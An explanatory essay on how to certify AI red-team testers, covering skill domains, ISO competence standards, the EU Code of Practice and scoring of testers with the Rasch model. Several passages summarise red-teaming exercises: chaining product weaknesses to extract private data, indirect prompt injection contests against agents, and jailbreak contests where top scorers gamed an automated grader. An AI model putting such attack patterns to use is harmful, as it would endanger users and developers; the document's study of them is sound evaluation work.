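# Qualifying AI red-team experts: credentials by domain, reassessment of skill, and assurance levels

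## Red teaming and the proposal to qualify the people who do it

AI red teaming is the practice of testing an AI model or system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. Testers may try to get a chatbot to give advice it should refuse, an image generator to draw abusive pictures, or an office assistant to leak files it can open. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to war games, first a tabletop exercise that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy, and then Cold War simulations at the RAND Corporation, where red stood for the Soviet Union. Computer security took up the idea in the 1980s, using red teams to imitate attackers so that defenders could learn where they were weak. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) treats AI red teaming as a specialised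 form of cybersecurity red teaming.

Official definitions of AI red teaming do not quite agree. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI described it as a "structured testing effort" that looks for an AI system's weaknesses, often with the developer's cooperation. *AI Red Teaming*, guidance published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in November 2024, defined it as third-party evaluation. Read strictly, CISA's definition excludes tests that a company's own staff run on its products. Practitioners mostly use the broader definition.

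### Testing a model and testing a system

The target of a red-team test can be a model or a system. A model is the trained network by itself. A system is the product a company builds around the model, with input filters, databases, connections to other software, and users.

Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products, including both models and finished applications. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* why results from testing one do not carry over to the other. An attack that works on the bare model may fail against the finished product, while a test confined to the model will miss faults in the filters and databases around it. In one operation the team extracted private user data by combining weaknesses in several parts of a product. Risk also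 depends on use, and the same language model poses far more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing.

Majumdar and colleagues extend system-level red teaming further, to seven stages from a product's inception to its retirement, and would have the red team first ask whether the problem needs AI at all. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024, and CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) reports that most exercises still test one model in isolation, partly because testers have little time.

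### Who does the testing

Someone who advertises for "a red teamer" could get people who do different kinds of work. Some testers are company staff, like Microsoft's, and others work for outsourcing firms that developers hire. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, such contractors described the job as simulating an attacker to find technical risks. A risk-management specialist in the same study compared it to content moderation done ahead of time, and another participant belonged to a four-person team in which each member monitored a different set of keywords.

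Developers also bring in outside specialists. OpenAI has done so since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Government AI safety institutes use red teaming in their own evaluations. Members of the public also take part as paid online workers, competition entrants, and visitors to events such as the 2023 exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON. *Reality Check* (2025) presents public red teaming as a way to complement expert work and cover more kinds of risk.

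### What "this model was red-teamed" leaves out

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argued early on that the term "red teaming" covers too much. They examined six exercises, including Microsoft's tests of Bing Chat, OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 and the DEF CON event, and classified 104 research papers. They found three types of team: handpicked subject experts, crowds, and language models that attack other models.

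Crowd testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and those at the live event could complete only one, while two developers reported six to seven months of testing before release. The time allowed affected what testers found. Some crowdworkers kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harder kinds may have gone untested. Experts had looser limits and sometimes received versions of the model without its safety guardrails.

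Reporting also varied. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and none had its costs fully reported. Testers found problems in all six cases, yet no developer decided against release, and outsiders often could not tell whether the problems had been fixed. The survey found no reporting standard and no agreement on who should do the testing. It concluded that red teaming, offered as the answer to every safety worry, "verges on security theater". The sample is small and limited to what companies chose to disclose, so better practice may exist undisclosed. Still, firms with red-teaming experience were asking the US standards agency NIST for concrete guidance at the time.

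Later reviews have found similar variation. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and identified thirteen dimensions on which the instructions differ. Required expertise ranges from none stated to licensed professionals, and time limits range from thirty minutes to two weeks. They write that two exercises that nominally test the same system for the same class of harm may have almost no instruction properties in common. Their appendix gives a level of tester expertise for only 15 of the 38 manual exercises, and a duration for nine.

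The two reviews share several authors and both rely on public reports, so the second is not an independent check on the first. Other work raises similar concerns. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that people still disagree about what red teaming is and when it works. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), based on 22 interviews, reports that industry testing is often confidential, which leaves a buyer little to inspect.

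Drafting has now begun on a technical specification for AI red teaming, which the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) registered as a work item in April 2025. But as of July 2026, the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still listed specifications matched to the attacker's strength, with rules on team composition, among the projects for others to take up.

A buyer who is told that a product "was red-teamed" cannot tell from that phrase how much testing was done. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* (2025) puts prices at $25,000 for basic automated testing and $200,000 for an assessment of the full stack, and a seller can make the same claim after either one. The phrase also sounds like a guarantee, although according to CSET's account of its workshop, a red team can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does.

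### The 2024 proposal

In *Securing the Future of GenAI* (May 2024), Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues suggested qualifying red teamers. The paper summarises a one-day workshop that Google, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Stanford University organised in October 2023. They argued that nobody can build a completely safe generative model, so some of the protection has to come from the people and procedures around it, and that the US military has long experience of controlling dangerous technology in this way.

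They pick out four military practices:

- **Qualification.** Service members demonstrate enough knowledge for the service to entrust them with a weapon. The harder and riskier the technology, the harder the process.
- **Roles and responsibilities.** The organisation decides who may use which system for which purpose, according to qualification.
- **Continuous exercise and assessment.** People keep a qualification by passing regular assessments.
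- **Standard procedures.** Everyone trains on the same doctrine, tactics and techniques.

Qualification also helps assign blame, because a qualified person cannot plead ignorance after an accident as easily as an unqualified one.

The military also qualifies whole units. An aircraft carrier must qualify as a ship before it may launch and recover jets, because a captain, a helmsman, deckhands and pilots who are each competent can still fail to coordinate. This part of the model suits red teaming well. Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming fundamentally a team exercise, and *AI Security Priorities* calls for elite teams that combine conventional security skills with knowledge of AI. Few people have both, and a group of individually certified people may still lack one of them.

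Most of the discussion concerns people who use AI, such as teachers who grade with it or doctors who review records with it. Red teaming appears only as an example in the closing paragraph. Christodorescu and colleagues write that it is not enough to state that red teaming was successful, since much depends on how comprehensive the test was. They call for standardised benchmarks and for qualified experts with credentials in a specific field, such as video models. The qualification would cover roles and responsibilities, continuous assessment of skills, and standard assurance levels and procedures for models.

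The proposal includes no examination, no list of levels and no institution to run them, and the paper's recommendations do not return to it. The paper does list the groundwork for any AI qualification, including learning objectives, operating procedures, and organisations with funding and oversight, and it argues against waiting for the technology to settle.

The military comparison is weak in one respect, because a sailor qualifies on a known machine under procedures that earlier crews refined, while a red teamer is valuable partly for finding failures that no procedure lists. Bullwinkel and colleagues insist that red teaming is not benchmarking because benchmarks measure harms that people already understand, while their team often has to define new ones. A scheme could probably handle the conflict between set procedures and open exploration by fixing a minimum that every test must include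 and reserving time for exploration, but the 2024 paper does not address it.

### Four terms

People use the vocabulary of qualification loosely, and the differences matter to anyone who designs a scheme.

| Term | Applies to | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | A person | Any recognised proof of a stated competence | A course certificate or a competition result |
| Certification of persons | A person | A formal decision, by a body that tested the person, that he or she meets a published standard | An examining body certifies a tester for video models |
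| Accreditation | An organisation | A formal decision that the organisation is competent to test, certify or inspect | An accreditation body approves that examining body |
| Assurance level | A completed test | A graded label for how much confidence the test justifies | A higher level for a long test of the whole system than for a short test of the model |

Every certification is a credential, but a certificate of attendance is not evidence of skill. A firm's accreditation does not show that each of its employees is competent. An assurance level describes how far a buyer can rely on a test's findings, not how good the model is. A thorough test that uncovers ten serious flaws therefore deserves a high level. The phrase "model assurance levels" in the 2024 paper could be misread as meaning grades for the model.

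### Why the parts need one another

A hypothetical example shows how much the testers' skill matters. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that a product contains a certain serious flaw. Two teams test the product using the same written procedure. If the flaw is present, Team A has a 90% chance of finding it and Team B has a 20% chance. Neither team reports flaws that do not exist. Both teams report that they found no flaws.

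A clean report from Team A lowers the chance that the flaw is there from 50% to about 9% (0.05 ÷ 0.55), while one from Team B lowers it only to about 44% (0.40 ÷ 0.90). If the assurance level were based on the procedure alone, both reports would receive the same level. Setting the level properly requires measuring each team's detection rate.

Team A's figure of nine in ten also depends on the kind of target, the time allowed and the degree of access. With one hour and a chat window, the same people might do no better than Team B. A credential that reads "expert red teamer" therefore gives the buyer no figure to work with. It needs to state the procedure and conditions under which the holder earned it.

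The figure also becomes outdated, because developers repair old weaknesses and new models bring different ones. A rate measured on last year's targets may therefore overstate what the tester can find today. Without continuous assessment, both the credential and any level that relies on it gradually lose their meaning.

The tester's domain matters for the same reason. A buyer who wants a model to summarise text, the use that Christodorescu and colleagues mention alongside their video example, learns very little from knowing that a certified video specialist tested it.

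## Deciding what a tester must be able to do in each domain

Examiners first have to decide what red teamers must be able to do. Designers of professional examinations call this step a job analysis. They list the tasks that people in the job carry out, identify the knowledge and skill each task requires, and separate what everyone in the job needs from what only some need. The 2024 proposal named video models as a field but did not list what a specialist in it would have to do.

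One tester interviewed for *Organization Matters* described a working day that could serve as a first task list. The tester reads about new tools and threats, designs a test plan with colleagues, sets up an environment, simulates attacks, watches how the system responds, analyses the results, writes a report and sends suggestions to other departments. Each of the seven tasks besides attacking also requires specific knowledge. To design the plan, the tester must know who will use the product and who might abuse it. To watch the responses, the tester must be able to recognise a harmful one, which for a chatbot that discusses medicine means knowing some medicine.

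A job analysis describes the work as employers have arranged it, and they may have arranged it badly. In the same study, the member of the four-person keyword team said that the team never discussed anything beyond the keywords on its list. An analyst who studied only that team would produce an examination in keyword monitoring. Several interviewees also proposed repairs, which is defenders' work, so a scheme has to decide whether to include repair in the qualification. It is probably better to leave it out of the minimum, because a buyer of an independent test does not want testers to assess their own repairs.

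### A model from IT security

ISO and IEC have already decided what people who test the security of ordinary IT products must be able to do, in their 19896 series. Part 1 sets out the concepts. Part 2, published in January 2026, covers testers of cryptographic modules (ISO/IEC, 2026). Part 3 covers evaluators who work under ISO/IEC 15408, the standard better known as the Common Criteria.

In the introduction to Part 3, ISO/IEC (2025) gives a reason for setting requirements on individuals that fits red teaming well. Evaluators run set tests but also devise tests for the particular product, so results from different laboratories are comparable only if their evaluators are comparably skilled. AI testers devise even more of their own tests. In fathomai's essay *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, describes a carmaker's worry that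 an AI assistant would distract drivers. No test for that existed, so the evaluators had to invent one.

The full 2024 draft of Part 1, from ISO/IEC (2024), shows how the series separates common from special knowledge. Every tester needs to know the relevant standard, its test methods, the certification body's procedures, and how products are designed and retired. For each technology area, such as biometrics, operating systems or smartcards, there are four further kinds of knowledge:

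- the technology that goes into the products
- how people use the products, or are meant to
- the weaknesses typical of that technology
- the setting in which the products operate

A tester of an image-to-video generator would need to know how such models and their filters work and usually fail, what people make with the models, and what changes when the customer is a newsroom or a school.

ISO/IEC also list fifteen typical skills for testers. Most could go into a red teamer's syllabus unchanged, including understanding the boundaries of the target, adapting a method and writing an understandable report, but two need rethinking. The first is the ability to repeat a test and get the same result. A generative model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a red teamer has to run enough attempts to report a rate. The second is vulnerability analysis, which is the core of a red teamer's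 job but comes last on the list, with a note that it applies only in some schemes.

Testers can hold a different competency level in each area. At level 1 they work under supervision, at level 2 they work alone on some matters, and at level 3 they can handle every method a project requires and advise on at least one technology area. The same person could be at level 3 for operating systems and level 1 for biometrics. An AI scheme could copy these separate levels, which would be more informative than a single grade of "expert".

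The 2025 edition of Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2025) also removed experience, education and effectiveness from the elements of competence, keeping only knowledge and skills, after comments from ISO's committee on conformity assessment. It defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". Degrees and years on the job may help a person become competent, but they no longer count as part of competence. An annex still includes a sample record of experience, which in the 2024 draft had columns for hours worked, project complexity and supervisor.

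The analogy is weakest at the first item on the common list, the standard itself. Common Criteria evaluators study the Common Criteria, but AI red teaming has no settled equivalent, so whoever designs a scheme will have to write that part of the syllabus and expect to revise it.

### Three ways to divide the field

The draft of Part 3 from ISO/IEC (2025) defines a technical domain as a family of products that call for specific competencies, especially in vulnerability analysis, and for a shared understanding of how capable an attacker would have to be. Based on this definition, credentials should be separate where finding weaknesses takes different skills, but not because products differ in branding or price.

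Separate credentials for text, image, video, voice and agents would be easy for buyers to understand, but these types of model are merging. *VPA-Guard* (2026), a study of attacks on image-to-video generators, describes a recent model from the Chinese company Kuaishou that produces pictures and voiceovers together. A tester trained only on silent video would miss part of what it can do. A text credential, on the other hand, would be too wide. As fathomai point out, the same model can be used for customer service, clinical recommendations or financial underwriting, and each use has its own ways of failing.

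Another option is to divide by subject of harm, such as biology, cybersecurity or hate speech. This matches existing expertise, since universities train people by subject. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025) takes this approach for the most powerful models. It specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. However, a biologist may know which answers are dangerous but not how to get a model to give them. Some subjects, such as loss of control, also lack a profession to recruit from.

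Dividing credentials by part of the system would mean separate ones for the trained model, the filters around it, and the software and data it connects to. Security testers would find this familiar, and Part 3 similarly sets out skills for particular classes of security function. This division is weak because some of the worst failures involve more than one part, like the one that let Microsoft's team extract private data. Three specialists who each tested one part of that product might all have reported nothing serious.

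Finding weaknesses takes different skills depending on the type of model, the subject and the part of the system, so a scheme must cover all three. With five types of model, four subjects and three parts of the system, a certificate for every combination would mean 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 certificates, many of them with no holders. Separate endorsements for each type, subject and part would number only 5 + 4 + 3 = 12, and a buyer could require that a team hold the right ones between its members. This design assumes that skills add up, but someone with a video endorsement and a biology endorsement may still not know which laboratory techniques a video teaches better than a written page. That risk seems worth taking at the start, with combined endorsements added later where experience shows a gap.

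### A worked example

Comparing two products shows how much of a tester's job is common to both. One summarises text documents, and the other turns a photograph and a written prompt into a short video with sound.

| Skill | Text summariser | Image-to-video generator | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Who supplies the documents, and who acts on the summary? | Who uploads the photo, who appears in it, and who sees the clip? | Yes |
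| Reporting a failure | Document, settings, number of attempts, summary | Photo, prompt, settings, number of attempts, clip | Yes |
| Judging severity | How bad is it to leave out a patient's allergy? | How bad is a clip of a real person committing a crime? | In part |
| Checking output against the source | Central, to find invented and missing facts | Minor | No |
| Judging a picture and a prompt together | Not needed | Central, since each may be harmless alone | No |
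| Spotting harm across a sequence of frames | Not needed | Central | No |
| Handling real people's likenesses | Limited to statements about named people | Central | Barely |
| Judging sound against picture | Not needed | Central | No |

The video rows come from documented risks. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) is a set of 392 image and text prompts in ten categories of harm. It focuses on a case that earlier benchmarks neglected, in which a user supplies a harmless picture, often of a person, and the prompt makes that person do something malicious. A tester who checks only the picture would miss the harm. *VPA-Guard* accordingly rates the text prompt, the picture and prompt together, and the finished video on separate scales.

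*VMDT* (2025), a benchmark for video models, covers harm that emerges only across a sequence of frames, and flashing that can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. Neither is visible in a single frame, so a video specialist has to watch clips at full speed. If the generator also produces speech, the specialist has to listen too, because adding a voice that matches the lips can turn a harmless clip of a politician at a lectern into a forgery.

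Skill in grading severity carries over between domains only in part. The procedure is the same in each: the tester defines the harm, grades it on a scale and gives reasons. But a tester's sense of how serious a harm is does not carry over, and even the definition of harm varies. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and applied the evaluators used in them to identical outputs. The verdicts differed enough to change conclusions about how models compare. Some evaluators counted any answer that was not a refusal as harmful, while others counted only answers that could plausibly cause harm. Two certified testers could disagree in the same way, so the common syllabus has to teach one definition and the report has to state it.

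*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that harm ratings from people without subject knowledge swung by 100 points between prompts with the same dangerous meaning but different wording. The raters seem to have reacted to how alarming the text looked. A tester who doesn't understand nuclear reactors may do the same with a chatbot that discusses them, and a general red-teaming course would not fix that.

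### Does domain knowledge change what testers find?

In the Google study *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 people attacked a language model in 8,360 written conversations and 286 people rated the results. Each attacker tried to make the model break an assigned rule. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a group defined by race, gender or both. Members of the named group carried out half of these attacks, and outsiders carried out the rest. Raters normally belonged to the group too, but outsiders rated some conversations for comparison.

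Insiders judged that the model had broken the rule more often than outsiders did, in 45% of cases compared with 39%. (The paper's text gives 30% for outsiders, but its results tables give 39% and 38%.) Most of the gap came from hate speech, where the figures were 50% and 41%. For stereotypes they were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Insiders more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders were more willing to excuse an answer because it included a disclaimer.

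Insiders' attacks got the model to break the targeted rule 26% of the time and outsiders' attacks 29%, a difference within chance. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a qualification scheme should prioritize who judges the output over who attacks. It could let generalists attack and require specialists to rate the output.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this result. No answer key existed, so a higher rate of "rule broken" ratings does not show that the ratings were more accurate. Only 17% of the conversations in the comparison had ratings from both insiders and outsiders, so part of the gap may come from the groups rating different conversations. Agreement among raters was also modest, reaching 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Belonging to a group is also a different kind of knowledge from professional training.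 Weidinger and colleagues assigned medical professionals and fact-checkers to rate conversations in their fields but did not compare those ratings with laypeople's.

Medicine offers a case closer to professional expertise. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) had 80 clinicians, medical and engineering students, and technical staff test versions of ChatGPT with realistic clinical cases. Six medically trained reviewers found 20.1% of the 1,504 responses inappropriate. For text summarisation the figure was 22.7% (39 of 172), and two thirds of those 39 contained factual errors. Because the testers were trying to make the model fail, these rates are a poor guide to how often it fails in ordinary use.

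Two of the published examples show where clinical knowledge probably mattered and where it did not. In one, the model calculated a pregnant patient's due date as about three months after her last period, an error any adult could catch. In the other, a user asked for part of a clinical note about a fictional patient, and the model added an unrequested social history. It gave a white patient a supportive family and a teaching job, but described a Black patient as divorced and living alone. A layperson reading one of these notes might have found it thorough. To see both faults, a reviewer had to know what belongs in that part of a note and compare several notes.

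Chang and colleagues had no comparison group of novices, however, so they cannot show how much the clinicians added. None of the other studies here gave experts and novices the same target and the same hours and then counted what each group found. A scheme designer needs that comparison more than any other, and it would make sense to run it during the first pilot examinations.

Practitioners say that domain knowledge matters but mostly work without it. One interviewee for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* said that classifying harm often takes domain expertise, and others stressed that harm depends on law, language and culture. Yet none of the 22 interviewees reported working with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. One had worked with biologists, but on drug discovery. The interviewees' emphasis on language also suggests a requirement that dividing testers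 by model, subject or system doesn't cover. A tester who reads only English cannot judge a product's answers in Hindi, whatever other endorsements they hold.

### How many video testers are there?

*Organization Matters* reports interviews with 17 practitioners in China and gives the types of model that 15 of them worked on. Twelve tested text models and eight tested image models, but only two tested video and two tested audio. These counts total 24, so some testers cover more than one type. Two said their scope depended on the client or the task.

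Fifteen interviewees are too few to represent an industry, and the researchers found them through professional networks and personal referrals. The video market has also grown since. Still, more than half of the interviewees had been red teaming for less than a year, which suggests that experienced video testers are scarce. This causes trouble early, because a job analysis for video depends on such testers to describe the work, write the questions and mark the answers. A designer may have to recruit people from related trades, such as film editors, forensic video examiners and content moderators, and teach them how the models work.

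The study's table of participants also lists an engineer who doubled as a red teamer and was responsible for a psychological therapy product, and a product manager who covered school education. They may be good at the work, but their employers' products seem to have determined their domains, and nobody appears to have checked whether they knew those domains.

### Qualification by record: the EU Code of Practice

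The most prominent official statement of what a qualified testing team looks like is the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Appendix 3.4 applies to the evaluations in a full assessment of systemic risk, which a company must complete at least before it puts a model on the market. These include tests of whether the model's safeguards hold up under attack. The lighter checks that companies run throughout a model's life need not meet the requirement. For the full assessment, the Code requires teams that combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question. The Code then lists three "indicative" qualifications, any one of which can be enough:

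- a doctorate, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk
- having developed a published evaluation method for the risk that is either peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

An official can check a record like this in an afternoon, and no examination for AI evaluators needs to exist first. Other specialists have already looked at the person's work in peer review, and a published method that others use is good evidence that the person can design a test. The allowance for new fields keeps out fewer people than a strict degree rule would.

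The record doesn't show whether the person can find a flaw. A virologist with a doctorate and no experience of language models meets the first criterion, and so does a machine-learning researcher who has published on the relevant risk without ever attacking a system. The same list covers technical expertise "and/or" domain knowledge, so a buyer can't use it to check separately that a team has both. None of the criteria expires. A gifted attacker with two years' experience and no publications could fail all three, unless someone accepts the experience as equivalent. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, describes the buyer's difficulty in fathomai's essay: people's LinkedIn profiles "sound amazing, but have they ever really done any of this?"

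The EU's Code, published in July 2025, sets criteria that rest almost entirely on education and experience. In IT security, by contrast, ISO and IEC removed both from their definition of competence that November. The two documents have different purposes, and companies had to be able to apply the Code immediately. But a scheme meant to measure ability should use the Code's list at most as a condition for sitting the examination, and perhaps not at all.

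Appendix 3.5 requires more of outside evaluators. They must have significant expertise in the risk, be "technically skilled and experienced" in evaluating models, and protect confidential information. The Code includes no measure of skill here either, though the EU's AI Office is working separately on evaluator requirements. A company may go ahead without outside evaluators if it searches early for qualified ones, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A shortage of qualified people therefore weakens the requirement. If a credential defined "qualified" too narrowly, more companies could use this exception. A credible list of certified testers would make it harder to claim that nobody was available.

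### Keeping a place for people without credentials

Credentials may also shut out the people best placed to notice a harm. Examinations take time and money, and they favor people who already know the vocabulary. The field is already narrow, as only two of the 17 people interviewed for *Organization Matters* were women, and few of the testers drew on any research about users. Asked whom their work was meant to protect, they gave answers ranging from teenagers to "only consumers" of one shopping platform. A team like that could miss harms, since in *STAR*'s hate-speech ratings the model looked better behaved to outsiders than to the people under attack.

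A scheme can answer this by requiring a qualification for some roles and leaving others open. Planning the test, setting the severity scale and signing the report affect every finding, so those tasks justify a qualification. People without one can help with attacking and rating. One outsourced tester told the researchers that his company recruits "high-quality users" to work as attackers alongside its professionals, which is a partial commercial precedent. The company chose them for their skill at disruption, though, so a scheme would need to reserve separate places for affected people. The Code's signatories also recognise the importance of engaging "expert or lay representatives" of civil society in understanding a model's effects, which gives this approach some support.

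ISO's level 1, which allows work under supervision, fits these testers badly, because a disabled person who rates a chatbot's advice on disability may know more about the matter than the certified supervisor. Weidinger and colleagues' procedure is a better model. Two raters from the affected group each gave a judgement on a four-point scale with written reasons. If they differed by two points or more, a third member of the group read both arguments and added a rating, and the researchers kept all three. A scheme could adopt the same rule and forbid the certified lead to overwrite those ratings, though the lead could still record a different view beside them.

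## Measuring how good a red teamer is

Companies and government institutes have run several large competitions in which people attacked AI models for prizes. The results show that testers differ a great deal, but are much less useful for measuring how good a particular tester is.

### How much testers differ

The oldest large data set comes from the AI company Anthropic. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 paid American crowdworkers tried to make language models say harmful things. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks. To measure skill as well as activity, the researchers had a second AI model score how harmful the worst reply in each conversation was. They then used a statistical analysis of those scores to rate each worker's effectiveness. Some workers were clearly better than average and others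 clearly worse. Some of the most active workers reused a template and changed only a word or two, since Anthropic paid by the task.

In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a month-long public competition to attack AI agents, which are models that use tools and act for a user. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 and made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Leaderboards ranked the participants, but the paper compares the models.

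Gray Swan's next competition gives a better view of individuals. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people produced 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models. Contributions followed a Pareto pattern, with a few people supplying most of the total, and the researchers warn that a small number of skilled participants had an outsized influence on the results. They also found five families of attack that worked almost unchanged across several models and scenarios. Four of these families each came entirely from one person.

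Anthropic's tests of a new safeguard also had few top performers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack a version of the company's Claude model guarded by filters. The 183 active participants together spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. The best participant got answers to six of the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

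Anthropic then opened a similar test, with eight questions, to the public for a week. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, of whom four (about 1%) cleared all eight levels. Only one of the four used a single technique that worked on every level. The 339 seem to include only people who passed the first level, so the share of all entrants who cleared every level is probably lower.

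*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) describes an easier contest in which 72 players, about a third of the field, solved all 11 challenges while many others solved very few. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses 400 days of records from Crucible, a practice site run by the security company Dreadnode. Of its 1,674 users, 41.1% solved none of the 30 challenges. The median user made 18 attempts, and one user made 37,698, nearly 18% of all attempts.

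A few people account for most of the attempts and probably for a large share of the successes. The evidence on successes is weaker because participants in all these events chose how long to work, so someone at the top of a leaderboard may be unusually skilled or may have spent more time.

### Why a success rate is a poor score for a person

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. Researchers mostly use it to compare models. An employer could easily put it on a tester's record, but it would be misleading there.

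A red teamer's success rate depends heavily on the target. In the two-week competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the same pool of attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A tester who spent the competition on Gemini could look 17 times as good as an equally skilled tester who spent it on Claude. Success also varied with the type of agent, at 4.82% for attacks on tool-using agents and 2.51% for attacks on coding agents.

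A red teamer's success rate also depends on the number of tries and on what counts as a try. *Comparison requires valid measurement* calculates that if an attack works 1% of the time, a person who makes 392 tries and needs only one success has a 98% chance of getting it (1 − 0.99³⁹²). The figure of 392 comes from a published study that allowed its own method 392 responses per request and a rival method only one, then reported success rates of 89% and 31%. Success rates in the competitions also depend on what the organisers divide by.

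| Event | Successes per attempt | Successes by another count |
|---|---|---|
| Crucible (Mulla and colleagues) | 1.97% of queries | 48.79% of pairings of a user with a challenge |
| Gray Swan, 2025 (*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*) | about 3.4% of attempts | 12.7% of sessions |
| Gray Swan, second competition (Dziemian and colleagues) | 3.2% of chats | 12.8% of attacks submitted for judging |

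The measured success rate also depends on the judge. Wan and colleagues had eight automated judges mark identical responses from two models, and the resulting success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge marked 34 of one model's answers as harmful when the human annotator did not, and 32 of them appear to be refusals, so a tester scored by that judge would get credit for failed attacks. Raising the pass mark on another judge's five-point scale from 3 to 5 cut the success rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

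Checking that a judge is accurate overall does not solve this. *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes a hypothetical case in which attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems, and a judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured success rates are still 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This happens if the judge catches 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. Two equally good candidates would get different marks if each were examined on a different system.

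A red teamer's score also depends on how success is defined. Sharma and colleagues found that nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions when an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's, but none answered more than five when full detail was required. The best-scoring participants had mostly exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading, for example by collecting points with very long answers, so their marks partly measured how well they could beat a grader, which is not what an employer wants to know.

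Specialists in testing would call these problems of validity, meaning how well a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. More attempts make a rate more reliable, so a repeat would give a similar number, but they don't make it valid.

An examiner can remove most of these problems by giving every candidate the same targets, number of tries, judge and definition of success. The examiner can then rank the candidates fairly by raw score, but only within that sitting. Answers leak and developers replace their models, so next year's candidates will face different tasks. The examiner therefore needs a way to compare the two groups.

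### Separating skill from difficulty

The Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, does this for school and professional tests. It puts a person's skill, s, and a task's difficulty, b, on the same scale:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(b − s))

The chance that a tester solves a task depends only on the gap between the tester's skill and the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, then e⁰ = 1 and the chance is one half, so a task's difficulty is the skill level at which a tester has an even chance of solving it.

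A tester with s = 1 has a 73% chance of success on a task of difficulty 0, since 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 1 / 1.37. On a task of difficulty 2, the chance falls to 27%, since 1 / (1 + e¹) = 1 / 3.72. A weaker tester with s = 0 would have chances of 50% and 12% on the same tasks.

The stronger tester's chance of success is 23 percentage points higher on the easy task and 15 points higher on the hard one. Odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, give a steadier comparison. Under the model, they equal e^(s − b). The stronger tester's odds are 2.72 on the easy task and 0.37 on the hard one, and the weaker tester's are 1 and 0.14. The stronger tester's odds are 2.72 times as high on both tasks because the difficulty cancels out of the ratio. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which applies the model to a university test, calls this property specific objectivity.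 When the data fit the model, estimates of people's skill don't change if the group taking the test gets stronger or weaker.

An examiner could use the model to compare people who attempted tasks of different difficulty. Suppose Ana solves 7 of 10 tasks of difficulty 0, and Ben solves 3 of 10 tasks of difficulty 3. Ana has the higher success rate, 70% to 30%. Under the model, Ana's odds of 7 to 3 give a skill of 0 + ln(7/3) = 0.85, while Ben's odds of 3 to 7 give 3 + ln(3/7) = 2.15. Ben would therefore have a 54% chance of solving a new task of difficulty 2, and Ana a 24% chance.

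To estimate how difficult each task is, the examiner starts with a grid that has a row for each tester, a column for each task, and a pass or fail in each cell. Software then looks for the skills and difficulties that make those results most likely. Some cells can be empty, but shared tasks must link the testers. If nobody tries both Ana's tasks and Ben's, their skills can't be compared.

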